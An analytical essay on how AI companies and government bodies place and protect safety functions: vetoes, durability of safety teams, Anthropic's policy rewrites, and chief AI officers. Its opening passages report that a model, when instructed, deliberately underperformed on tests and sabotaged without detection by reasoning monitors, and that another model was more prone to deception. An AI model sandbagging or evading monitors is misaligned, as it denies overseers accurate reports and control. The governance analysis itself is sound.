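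There was also evidence against releasing Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control than its predecessor over its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read to catch bad behaviour. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI pointed out that these results came mostly from tests in which the model was told to misbehave, and that Astra broke fewer rules than its predecessor overall. Still, a careful person with a veto could have blocked the release because the model was becoming harder to monitor.

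OpenAI clarified some of the evidence only after the launch. On 9 September, according to the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests and added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". On 14 September, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on the danger of losing control of a model.

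Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know who made the release decision. OpenAI wrote "we" throughout its August and September posts. Under its rules, the decision belonged to Sam Altman or his delegate. The Chinese news item *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the Safety and Security Committee has the final say on releases, including Astra's, but cites no document for this. It also reports that Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's safety incidents.

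OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is just as hard to interpret. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that the model had done badly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier ones (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

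Jain may have advised against the release and persuaded Altman. The committee may have told Altman to stop, or he may have read the results and cancelled the release himself. All three would have produced the same announcement, but they would lead to different predictions about the next model, because only the committee could have stopped a chief executive who wanted to go ahead.

Jackson credits OpenAI with taking its duty to limit harm seriously but thinks a private company shouldn't be making such decisions. The US government had no formal part in the August delay. OpenAI voluntarily told the administration about it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

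OpenAI could clear up much of this without revealing secrets. Its framework already commits it to documenting the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. For each major release, the company could publish what the group recommended, who made the decision, whether the committee reviewed it and whether the committee asked for changes.

### Choosing someone who will say yes

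A chief executive who has to give someone a veto may choose a person who is unlikely to use it. A company might tolerate a stern adviser because it can ignore her, but pick someone more easygoing once the post comes with the power to stop a launch. The veto would then weaken the safety function in practice, despite adding to its formal power.

Suppose the company gives a veto to a lenient safety reviewer, who passes 60% of unsafe models and 98% of safe ones. Research, as before, passes 20% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones. If a release needs both approvals, 12% of unsafe models get through (0.2 × 0.6), along with 88% of safe ones. Now suppose the company instead keeps the stricter reviewer from before, who passes only 20% of unsafe models, as an adviser. If the chief executive follows half of her objections, 12% of unsafe models get through again. A strict adviser therefore stops more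 unsafe models than a lenient reviewer with a veto if the chief executive follows more than half of the adviser's objections.

A chief executive might give the veto to someone agreeable. That is a good reason not to let the chief executive fill the post, but a weak argument against the veto itself, because a chief executive can pick agreeable advisers too. At OpenAI, the leadership appoints the whole advisory group. Swiss banks address this problem by having their governing bodies appoint the chief risk officer. A committee of an AI company's board could likewise fill the post, and could consider whether a candidate has ever told an employer something it didn't want to hear.

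Christiano's appointment suggests that a company will sometimes put a critic in such a post. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and he lists slowing development among the things developers can do about it.

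However, he is only one member of a committee, and he joined six days after Astra's release. OpenAI also had unusual reasons to want a credible critic that month, after the Hugging Face incident and with two attorneys general relying on the committee. It might choose differently without those pressures.

Christiano thinks people should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee's confidentiality makes it hard to judge his own work that way. If the committee blocks a dangerous release, the public may not be able to tell who made the decision, because the announcement may again say only "we".

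### A veto nobody dares to use

Stopping a flagship launch could cost a company billions of dollars, and the person who stops it could lose most of her friends at work. She may decide to save the veto for a real emergency, then never use it because she is never sure enough that she is in one.

Whether a head of safety should use her veto depends on how drastic it is. Suppose releasing a faulty model would do 1,000 units of harm, cancelling the launch would do 100, and a two-week delay that fixed the fault would do 5. She should cancel only if she thinks the chance of a fault is above 10% (100 ÷ 1,000), but she should ask for a delay if she thinks it is above 0.5% (5 ÷ 1,000). If she can only cancel, she will let through a model with a 5% chance of a fault, even though a two-week delay would have fixed any fault.

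Companies should also give veto-holders smaller powers, such as delaying a release, restricting who can use the model or requiring a particular safeguard. OpenAI, for example, sold Astra widely but at first limited its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The company acknowledged that the limits would prevent some legitimate work on fixing security flaws, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

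A company can also make a veto less personally difficult for the person who issues it by agreeing in advance which results will stop a model. OpenAI introduced "blocking" alignment tests that Astra models have to pass before wider use inside the company. When a model fails one, the head of safety doesn't have to argue for stopping it. Staff debate the pass mark earlier, and people tend to be more reasonable before they know whose model will fail. However, they may set the mark too low or choose tests that miss the real problem.

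A veto may work even if nobody ever uses it. If product managers know that the head of safety would block a model without a certain safeguard, they will add it before she asks. Kolter has refused to discuss the committee's record, so it is unclear whether its power is effective. Knowing the number of vetoes wouldn't resolve this, and a list of the changes the company made after hearing the committee's concerns would be more useful.

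OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the company is capable of dropping a planned release. But it was already selling its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up only an improvement. Cancelling would be much harder if a rival were ahead and the company had nothing else to sell.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its earlier promise to pause, writing that if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe" (quoted by Axios). The argument is convenient for Anthropic, but it has some force against a long halt in development. It has much less force against delaying one product for two weeks to fix a known fault, since rivals are unlikely to gain much in that time.

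Under OpenAI's framework, the company may lower its own safety requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It has to say publicly that it is doing so, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. A head of safety who objects to a release could therefore lose the argument because of a competitor's recent release.

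Using the veto regularly on minor releases would probably help. If a head of safety holds back a small tool for a week two or three times a year, product managers get used to it, and the company finds out whether its procedure works. By the time she has to stop a flagship model, she and the executives who have to accept her decision will have been through the process before.

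## Durability: whether a safety function can be abolished or overruled later

A head of safety who delays launches gives other executives a reason to want her post moved, weakened or abolished. Durability is how hard it is for the people she restrains to do this, or to rewrite the rules she applies.

Several arrangements can make a safety function harder to abolish or overrule. If a statute creates the post, only lawmakers can abolish it. A fixed term protects the holder until a set date, and a rule that only the board can dismiss the holder prevents the chief executive from doing so. The holder may also owe duties to outsiders, such as a quarterly report to a regulator, who will notice if the reports stop. Publicity is probably the weakest protection, because a company can still close the office if it is willing to do so in front of its customers, staff and the press.

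### How long government agencies last

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) reports that more than half of the administrative agencies the United States created between 1946 and 1997 were gone by the end of that period. Political scientists used to think that government agencies almost never ended. Herbert Kaufman found in 1976 that only 27 of 421 American agencies had ended, but he sampled only 1923 and 1973, so he missed agencies that began and ended between those years.

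A change of president was one of the main threats to an agency's survival. An agency was about 67% more likely to end in a given year if the current president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. Agencies that Congress created by law were about half as likely to end as those that a president or department set up alone.

A second study, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004), tested which protections from the president helped agencies last. Of the 423 agencies it covered, 250 (59%) had ended by the end of 1997. Lewis's model predicts the logarithm of an agency's lifetime, so e raised to a feature's coefficient is how many times as long an agency with that feature tends to last as a similar one without it.

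| Feature of the agency | Coefficient | Effect on lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Congress created it by law | 0.49 | 1.6 times as long |
| Its budget avoids normal White House review | 1.41 | 4.1 times as long |
| Its leaders can't all come from one party | 1.16 | 3.2 times as long |
| Its leaders serve fixed terms | 0.43 | 1.5 times as long |
| A board or commission runs it | −0.69 | Half as long |

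Fixed terms had the smallest effect of the four protections and the weakest evidence. Budget independence had a much larger effect, which fits the history of Special Operations Command. But only 39 agencies had it, and they included government corporations and bodies belonging to Congress or the courts, which may last for other reasons.

Lewis gives two explanations for why protected agencies last. They are harder to end, and they stay closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to end them. The second suggests that a safety function needs a second superior who values its work, as well as rules that make it hard to close. In a company, that superior would usually be the board.

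These studies have a large gap in how they measure survival. Lewis counted an agency as ended only if the government abolished it or changed it so much that it lost its identity, so an agency that kept its name but lost most of its staff counted as a survivor.

### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors runs the nuclear power plants of American submarines and aircraft carriers. Admiral Hyman Rickover led it for more than three decades, mostly because of his reputation. In the early 1950s, Navy selection boards twice passed him over for promotion, which would normally have ended his career, and he was promoted only after senators intervened. He later stayed past retirement age through repeated short extensions. The Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* describes him as controversial but deeply respected in Congress. His protection was personal, and it ended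 in January 1982, when the Navy secretary pushed him to retire at 82.

On 1 February 1982, within days of Rickover's departure, President Reagan signed an executive order that gave the post some of the security Rickover had won for himself. Under the order, one person directs the nuclear propulsion units in both the Navy and the Department of Energy for an eight-year term, which the two departments' secretaries can shorten only if both agree (Reagan Library, 1982).

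A later president could have revoked the order with a signature. Congress wrote it into law in 1984, as the history website NR-HA recounts, and kept the arrangement when it reorganised the Department of Energy's nuclear work in 1999. The director also has independent authority to set and enforce the programme's safety standards.

Requiring two secretaries to agree can make the director much harder to remove. Suppose each secretary has a 10% chance of wanting the director gone in any given year. One secretary who could act alone would have a 57% chance of removing the director within eight years (1 − 0.9⁸). If both must want it in the same year, and they decide independently, the chance falls to about 8% (1 − 0.99⁸). But they may not decide independently, because both work for the president, and a president determined to remove the director could probably get both to agree.

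### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, failed tests. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for an independent office. It oversees trials of new weapons under realistic combat conditions.

The director's legal position looks strong. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and must give Congress reasons for any removal. The director's staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons. Another section forbids the Pentagon from deciding on full production of a major weapon until the director has reported on its tests to the defense secretary and Congress.

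The director can hold up production by not submitting that report, but the Pentagon can go ahead even if the report is unfavourable. In 1993 Congress also deleted a sentence under which the director reported to the secretary personally. The next year it gave the director the right to communicate views to the secretary without anyone else's approval.

In May 2025, defense secretary Pete Hegseth shrank the office without changing any of this. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), ordered the office to drop everything the law did not require, limited it to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, and ended its contractor support within a week. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. He also appointed a Navy testing official to perform the director's duties, so the president apparently didn't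 have to dismiss a director and explain why.

Sources measure the size of the cut differently.

| What they counted | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Civilian posts with someone in them | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| Civilian and military staff together | 94 | 45 | 52% |

The first two rows come from Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The 94 comes from a defense official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The official's total for all staff is lower than Breaking Defense's number of filled civilian posts, so the two must have used different definitions. By either source's figures, the office lost at least half its staff.

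A year later, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the consequences in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It reports that the office oversaw 265 weapons programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025. The staff cuts don't explain the whole drop, because some programmes had merged and the Pentagon had cancelled others. Even with fewer programmes to oversee, the number per civilian employee rose from about 2.5 to 5.8. By January 2026 the office had 45 authorised civilian posts, and filling them all would lower the figure to 3.8.

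The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, including some in fields they didn't know. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the contract with the outside company that managed it had stopped. The office had also lost its senior civilian deputies. According to GAO findings quoted by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), these deputies had dealt with the military on more equal terms and kept the office running when administrations changed.

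Staff also worried that the armed services could avoid oversight by using a faster purchasing route. The office was watching 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route in February 2026. The exception for "similarly safe or safer" models in METR's draft framework could likewise let an AI company avoid oversight.

Before the cuts, the law already required the director to have "sufficient professional staff". In December 2025 Congress added that the secretary must request enough money for the office to do its job. The word "sufficient", which Anthropic also uses for its safety resources, lets the secretary judge how much is enough. A numerical rule would be harder to evade. If the law had required Congress's consent to cut more than 20% of the staff in a year, Hegseth would have needed that consent before making the cuts.

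Public access to the office's reports also proved fragile. By the end of July 2026, the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross covered in Air Force Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The law requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version, but its section on the office doesn't explicitly require anyone to put it online.

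### Why one office kept its strength

Both offices had a statute and supporters in Congress, so those protections can't explain the difference. Naval Reactors also has a fixed term for its director, and a second department has a say in removing that person. But Hegseth could weaken the test office without removing its director, and an eight-year term for the director would not by itself have protected the other staff.

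The more important difference is probably what each office does. Naval Reactors designs and maintains the reactors as well as setting the safety rules, so a Navy secretary who cut its staff by three quarters would soon have submarines that couldn't leave port. A defense secretary who cuts the test office gets fewer critical reports and possibly faster deliveries. Any harm comes years later, when a weapon fails in combat, and may be hard to trace to a missing test.

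Naval Reactors may also have been lucky that no secretary wanted to cut it this deeply. Two offices are too few to tell these explanations apart.

Most AI safety teams resemble the test office. Evaluators write reports that can delay a product, and a company that loses its evaluators can still release models. Staff who run misuse filters or protect the model's weights are closer to Naval Reactors, because customers and executives would notice within days if those staff stopped working. A company could make its evaluation team more durable by putting it in the same unit as those staff, but the evaluators would then be judging safeguards their own colleagues built, so the company would need someone else to check the safeguards.

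### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has closed at least three teams with safety-related work since 2024, and the Financial Times reported that it had closed a fourth.

| Team | Main job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI much smarter than people | Announced July 2023, closed May 2024 |
| AGI readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AI as capable as people | Closed October 2024, when its head left |
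| Mission alignment | Explaining and promoting the company's mission | Set up September 2024, closed February 2026 |
| Preparedness | Testing for catastrophic dangers | Set up October 2023, reportedly closed July 2026; OpenAI denies this |

The first and third teams lasted ten and seventeen months, while the agencies in Lewis's data had a median lifetime of ten years. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI is a young company that reorganises often and a team formed in 2023 could not yet have lasted ten years. But these teams had none of the protections listed at the start of this section. No law required them, their heads had no fixed terms, and executives could close them without asking the board.

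The work usually carried on somewhere else, as it normally does in government, where another agency takes over the functions of one that has ended. But the organisation lost a group with its own head, who could argue for the group's budget and complain on its behalf, and that may be the part that matters most for safety.

The disputed case is the most important one, because OpenAI's Preparedness team tested for the dangers that the company's main safety rules cover. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. TNW repeated the report and included a reply from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that OpenAI had "strong research leaders across cybersecurity, biological and chemical, and AI self-improvement capabilities", who all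 reported to Saachi Jain, "our head of safety". The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

TNW notes that nobody disputes the assignment of biological and cyber risks to separate senior people, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The two accounts disagree over whether several specialists who report to Jain still make up a preparedness team. Dylan Scandinaro had led the team for about five months and now works on self-improving AI. OpenAI's May governance framework includes a Head of Preparedness, so the company could clear up much of the dispute by announcing who holds the post.

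There is also a case for spreading safety work across teams, since colleagues may ignore a central team's warnings. OpenAI slowed down its Astra model in August, after the reported closure, so someone there could still raise an alarm. But a dispersed function is easier to shrink unnoticed. If OpenAI moved two of five biology specialists to product work next spring, the change might go unreported because no team had closed.

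OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has outlasted most of these teams, and since October 2025 it has been backed by conditions OpenAI agreed with two attorneys general. That fits the idea that duties to outsiders help a safety function last, although a committee of directors is much cheaper to keep than a research team.

### Anthropic rewrites its rules

A company can also keep its safety staff but change the rules they apply. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest example, because the company publishes old versions and a log of changes.

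Anthropic's original promise to pause was weaker than many people thought. GovAI explains that the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was close to causing a global catastrophe. A later version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Both exceptions were easy to miss, and Anthropic did little to correct the impression that its promise was firm.

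When Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026, it also moved its strongest security standard from its own commitments to its industry-wide recommendations. That standard was meant to stop governments from stealing a model. Anthropic kept the protections it already had.

Besides the worry that less careful companies would take the lead, Anthropic's main reason was that the old rules encouraged wishful thinking. If declaring a model dangerous would trigger a costly pause, staff had an incentive to conclude that it was below the threshold. This is a good argument, and it applies to almost any rule that heavily penalises an honest report.

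Critics can also point to the timing. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research. Under the old policy, reaching that threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the most pressing risks of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, the new policy set a higher threshold and dropped the commitment to make that case. Anthropic did start publishing regular risk reports, which may include some of what the case would have covered, and it had already promised reports on sabotage risk. Even so, a safety officer can't rely on a rule that the company may replace just as it is about to apply.

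GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an honest statement to a promise it would break. They also valued the new risk reports, because these cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use. But they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the extra openness. Anthropic would also still be "grading its own homework", since outside review of the reports was required only in narrow circumstances. They suggested that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals.

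Later versions partly addressed the complaint about outside review. Version 3.1, in April, made it clearer that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought a pause was appropriate, but this adds little because any company can stop its own work. Version 3.2, later that month, matters more because it lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. It also requires Anthropic to brief the trust regularly.

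The trust can therefore get information that the executives haven't selected, so it is a plausible second superior of the kind Lewis's research favours. But Anthropic gave the trust these powers in its own policy and could remove them the same way. It issued four versions in the policy's first 29 months and four more between February and May 2026, although most of the later changes were small. The trust's powers would be much more durable if any reduction in them required its consent.

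Employees are another check on quiet changes. In March, Anthropic published an updated policy against retaliation, with more ways to report breaches and an informal way to ask whether something might be a breach. The policy helps an employee who thinks the company is breaking its current rules, but it helps less if the company has properly changed those rules.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have begun to require companies to explain how they organise safety work, but they have mostly left the structure to the companies.

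The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to regulating where safety authority sits. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to define responsibilities for severe risks at each level of the company, including who oversees the risks, who manages them day to day, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance. The developer must also give these people adequate staff, money, information and computing power. The code therefore covers most of what OpenAI's superalignment team lacked, but "adequate" has the same weakness as "sufficient". The code also doesn't set a term of office for a head of safety or give the board sole power to dismiss her.

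California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that describes its internal governance, and must follow it. It may change the framework but must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. The law protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report certain dangers or violations, and requires an anonymous channel whose reports reach the company's directors.

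These rules would make it risky for a company to ignore its framework in secret, but it could still openly remove a head of safety's veto and explain why. The protection for employees applies to individuals, so closing a whole team in a reorganisation may not count as retaliation against anyone in particular. The law also may not cover a company's best-known promises. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, as GovAI points out, and can revise its scaling policy without changing that framework.

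New York's RAISE Act started out slightly stronger on placement, because the bill legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to name senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The agreement also provided for a new office to oversee developers within the state department that regulates banks and insurers. The law is due to take effect in January 2027, so there is no record yet of the office using its powers.

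Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, offers a stronger model. It requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on the law and checks whether the organisation follows it. The employer may not tell the officer how to do this job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. The employer must provide the necessary resources and may not give the officer other duties that conflict with the role.

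A German case shows how much the exact wording of a protection against dismissal matters. In 2018 the engineering company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer, saying it was reorganising and would outsource the role. European law forbids dismissing officers for doing their job, and Leistritz could argue that it had a different reason. German law allows dismissal only for serious cause, and the German courts that first heard the case held that a reorganisation wasn't enough. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country may have this stricter rule, as long as the rule doesn't keep an unqualified officer in the post.

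AI companies also tend to close safety teams through reorganisations, so a rule like Germany's would address the right problem. But it would protect only one officer, and the Pentagon's test office shows how little a protected head can do after losing most of her staff. A stronger law for AI would cover the team as well. It could require a company to notify the regulator at least 60 days before closing the safety function or cutting it by more than a fixed percentage. The law would have to define who counts as safety staff, or companies would relabel people to avoid the rule.

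### Offices that outlive their usefulness

Durable offices can become a burden. Lewis himself worries that protected agencies accumulate until presidents can't manage the government. The support in Congress that protected Rickover from jealous colleagues also made it hard to replace him in old age. In AI, the dangers change faster than in naval engineering. Anthropic's February rewrite removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks and added sabotage by AI models. A law that froze the 2023 list would have kept staff testing for the risks Anthropic has since removed.

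Evidence from government suggests that offices are not closed mainly because they have stopped being useful, which weakens the case for keeping closure easy. Lewis found that agencies were most at risk when their political opponents took power. Among British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012, those that missed performance targets were no more likely to be closed, and the replacements for closed agencies performed no better. An AI company may be more disciplined than a government, but the executives who decide whether a safety team is still useful are often the ones whose launches it delays.

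The two possible mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Carpenter and Lewis point out in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that closing an agency is irreversible and replacing it is expensive. A company that keeps a useless safety team for an extra year wastes a year of salaries and computing power. If it disbands a useful one, it may discover the mistake only through an accident, and by then the team's best people may be working for competitors.

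A company can limit the burden by making the safety office durable and leaving its methods flexible. The head of safety could serve a single five-year term, during which a board committee could dismiss her for misconduct or poor work. She could change the tests whenever the dangers changed, provided she published her reasons. At the end of each term, the committee could ask outside evaluators whether the function was still worth keeping, and close it if they said no. The chief executive could argue for closure at that review, but couldn't bring the review forward because of an upcoming launch.

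## Organisations that use AI built by others

A ministry, bank or hospital that licenses an AI model can't retrain the model, but it decides how to use it, how carefully people check its output and when to switch it off. These choices can matter as much as the model. The same language model might draft letters in one office and recommend which disability claims to refuse in another.

Safety staff therefore need some authority over purchasing. Before signing a contract, the buyer can insist on seeing the vendor's test results and on being told when the vendor changes the model. After signing, it has much less leverage, and a system it tested in March may run on a different model by June. Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* counts 472 federal AI contracts in the United States in 2022 and 1,743 in 2026, so a safety officer who sees only what colleagues bring her will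 probably miss many purchases.

Safety officers also need authority over operations, because human review requires enough staff. Suppose a caseworker needs eight minutes to review a recommendation properly, which allows 60 reviews in an eight-hour day. If the system sends her 600 a day, she has 48 seconds for each. In October 2026, an IT official at the US Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Requiring a person to review every decision achieves little if the safety officer can't limit the number of decisions or get more reviewers.

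### Chief AI officers

The US government has tried to solve this by giving each agency a chief AI officer. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required the post in its 2024 memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The Trump administration replaced that memo with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which kept the post but changed its emphasis. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the officers as "change agents and AI advocates" who would no longer be "overseeing layers of bureaucracy".

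On paper the officers are fairly senior. At 24 major agencies they must belong to the top tier of federal managers. At other agencies, the 2025 memo lowered the minimum from grade 15, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, to grade 14. OMB's rules also make the officer an adviser to the agency's head and, at the major agencies, vice-chair of an AI board led by the deputy head.

Most of the officer's safety powers concern "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems, assess their effects and have someone independent review them. The officer can overrule a colleague who claims a system isn't high-impact, exempt small pilot projects from the requirements, and waive individual requirements.

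If a high-impact system doesn't meet the requirements and has no exemption, the agency must stop using it. OMB makes agencies and their AI officers jointly responsible for this. But it tells agencies to let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept risks, preferably those who answer for the results. The manager who wanted a tool may therefore be the one who accepts its risks.

Observers disagree about how much the 2025 memo loosened the rules. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, considers its waiver rules more permissive because an officer can grant a waiver when a requirement would create "an unacceptable impediment" to the agency's work. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes the waiver process as unchanged, and the 2024 memo did already allow waivers on that ground. Langevin is more convincing about independent review, which the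 AI officer or an advisory board had to do under the 2024 memo. Under the 2025 memo, anyone in the agency who didn't help develop the system can do it.

It is hard to tell how officers use these powers. Langevin looked at four agencies' plans and found that the Labor Department and a small justice agency expected to grant no waivers. Homeland Security and the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's shared technology, didn't disclose whether they had granted any.

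In *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) identified 80 chief AI officers at US federal agencies in October 2024, of whom 71 (89%) also held another post. The most common, at 29%, was chief information officer, the head of an agency's technology. Only one agency had hired its chief AI officer from outside government. Excluding the Pentagon, agencies that requested money for the officer's work asked for $270,000 on average, enough for one or two experienced staff.

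Two years later the pattern looks similar. The table groups the 15 cabinet departments using GovCIO Media & Research's *Who’s in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, updated in October 2026, with details from the same outlet's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that President Trump ordered agencies to use instead of "AI" in September.)

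| The AI officer's other work | Departments |
|---|---|
| Heads information systems or technology | Commerce, Education, Health and Human Services, Labor |
| Heads data or digital services | Agriculture, Defense, State, Transportation |
| Another senior role | Treasury, Veterans Affairs |
| Officer unknown or unclear | Energy, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, Interior, Justice |

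When one person holds both posts, their departure can leave both vacant. Housing and Homeland Security each had one official in charge of both technology and AI until that official left the role this year. Both departments have since found someone to run technology, at least temporarily, but GovCIO Media & Research couldn't establish whether either successor is also responsible for AI. Four of the ten officers it could identify are acting, which probably makes them easier to replace.

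Taka Ariga, who ran both data and AI at the Office of Personnel Management, told GovCIO Media & Research that holding several posts at once can speed up decisions and make clear who is accountable. But he also found that "while responsibilities multiplied, time did not". The head of technology at Homeland Security, one of the largest departments in the government, was also its AI officer and said he was spending more than half his time on AI, according to Axios' *Federal agencies tap chief AI officers* (2024).

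### The Pentagon's AI office

OMB's memo doesn't cover AI in national security systems, so the Pentagon sets its own rules for much of what it uses. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office spreads AI through the armed forces and oversees "Responsible AI", the department's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. A December 2021 memo created the office from four existing organisations and had it report directly to the deputy secretary of defense (DoD Inspector General, 2024).

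In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the office down a level, to report to the under secretary for research and engineering. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that some analysts feared this would bury the Pentagon's AI work. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting second-in-command, said the change had instead let the office "move much more quickly". Mapes was talking about delivering AI, which can get faster even if oversight gets weaker.

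The new superior also has limited power over the armed services. GAO found that the research and engineering office can't certify the military departments' budgets, according to The Washington Times (2026). If the Army wanted to buy AI without paying for testing, that office couldn't stop it by vetoing its budget.

In October 2026 GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* examined how the Pentagon's Responsible AI programme was faring. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. The department had 378 uses of AI at the time, or 126 for each filled post. This ratio somewhat overstates the shortage, because the armed services do much of the work themselves.

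The council that coordinates this work across the department stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed in August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). It lapsed before the move, while the office still reported to the deputy secretary, so a good reporting line evidently wasn't enough to keep it going. Officials blamed the lapse on other priorities, including work on generative AI tools. The staff shortage is more clearly connected to the move, since GAO found that the office was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it restructured.

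GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. In four cases, respondents said none of the system's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles, and in three they weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor its output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten systems are too few to represent 378. But the Air Force said it couldn't find out enough about the data or algorithms behind its suppliers' proprietary models, a problem most users will recognise.

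The conflict between promoting and policing AI exists even inside the Responsible AI Division. Officials told GAO that its task was to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous testing, and to ease policy barriers. Good testing can serve both aims, because commanders are more likely to use a system they trust. But the aims conflict when a system tests badly, and the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which calls for an "AI first" force, suggests that its leaders would then favour adoption.

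### Civilian harm and the school in Minab

The Pentagon has also had specialists whose job was to prevent civilian deaths, whatever technology a strike used. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, defense secretary Lloyd Austin approved a plan to put such specialists in military commands and create a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Congress wrote the centre into law in December 2022.

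In early 2025, under Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon moved to end this work. The department could not legally abolish the centre formally on its own, but it could take away staff, as Hegseth also did at the weapons-testing office that May.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, a military system supplied by the software company Palantir, uses AI to find and identify objects in images and video. It helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had split the checking, each would have had about 29 minutes per target, although planners had probably chosen many of the targets before the war.

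One American strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

The role of AI in that strike is disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played. His answer shows that a developer may learn little about how its own model is used.

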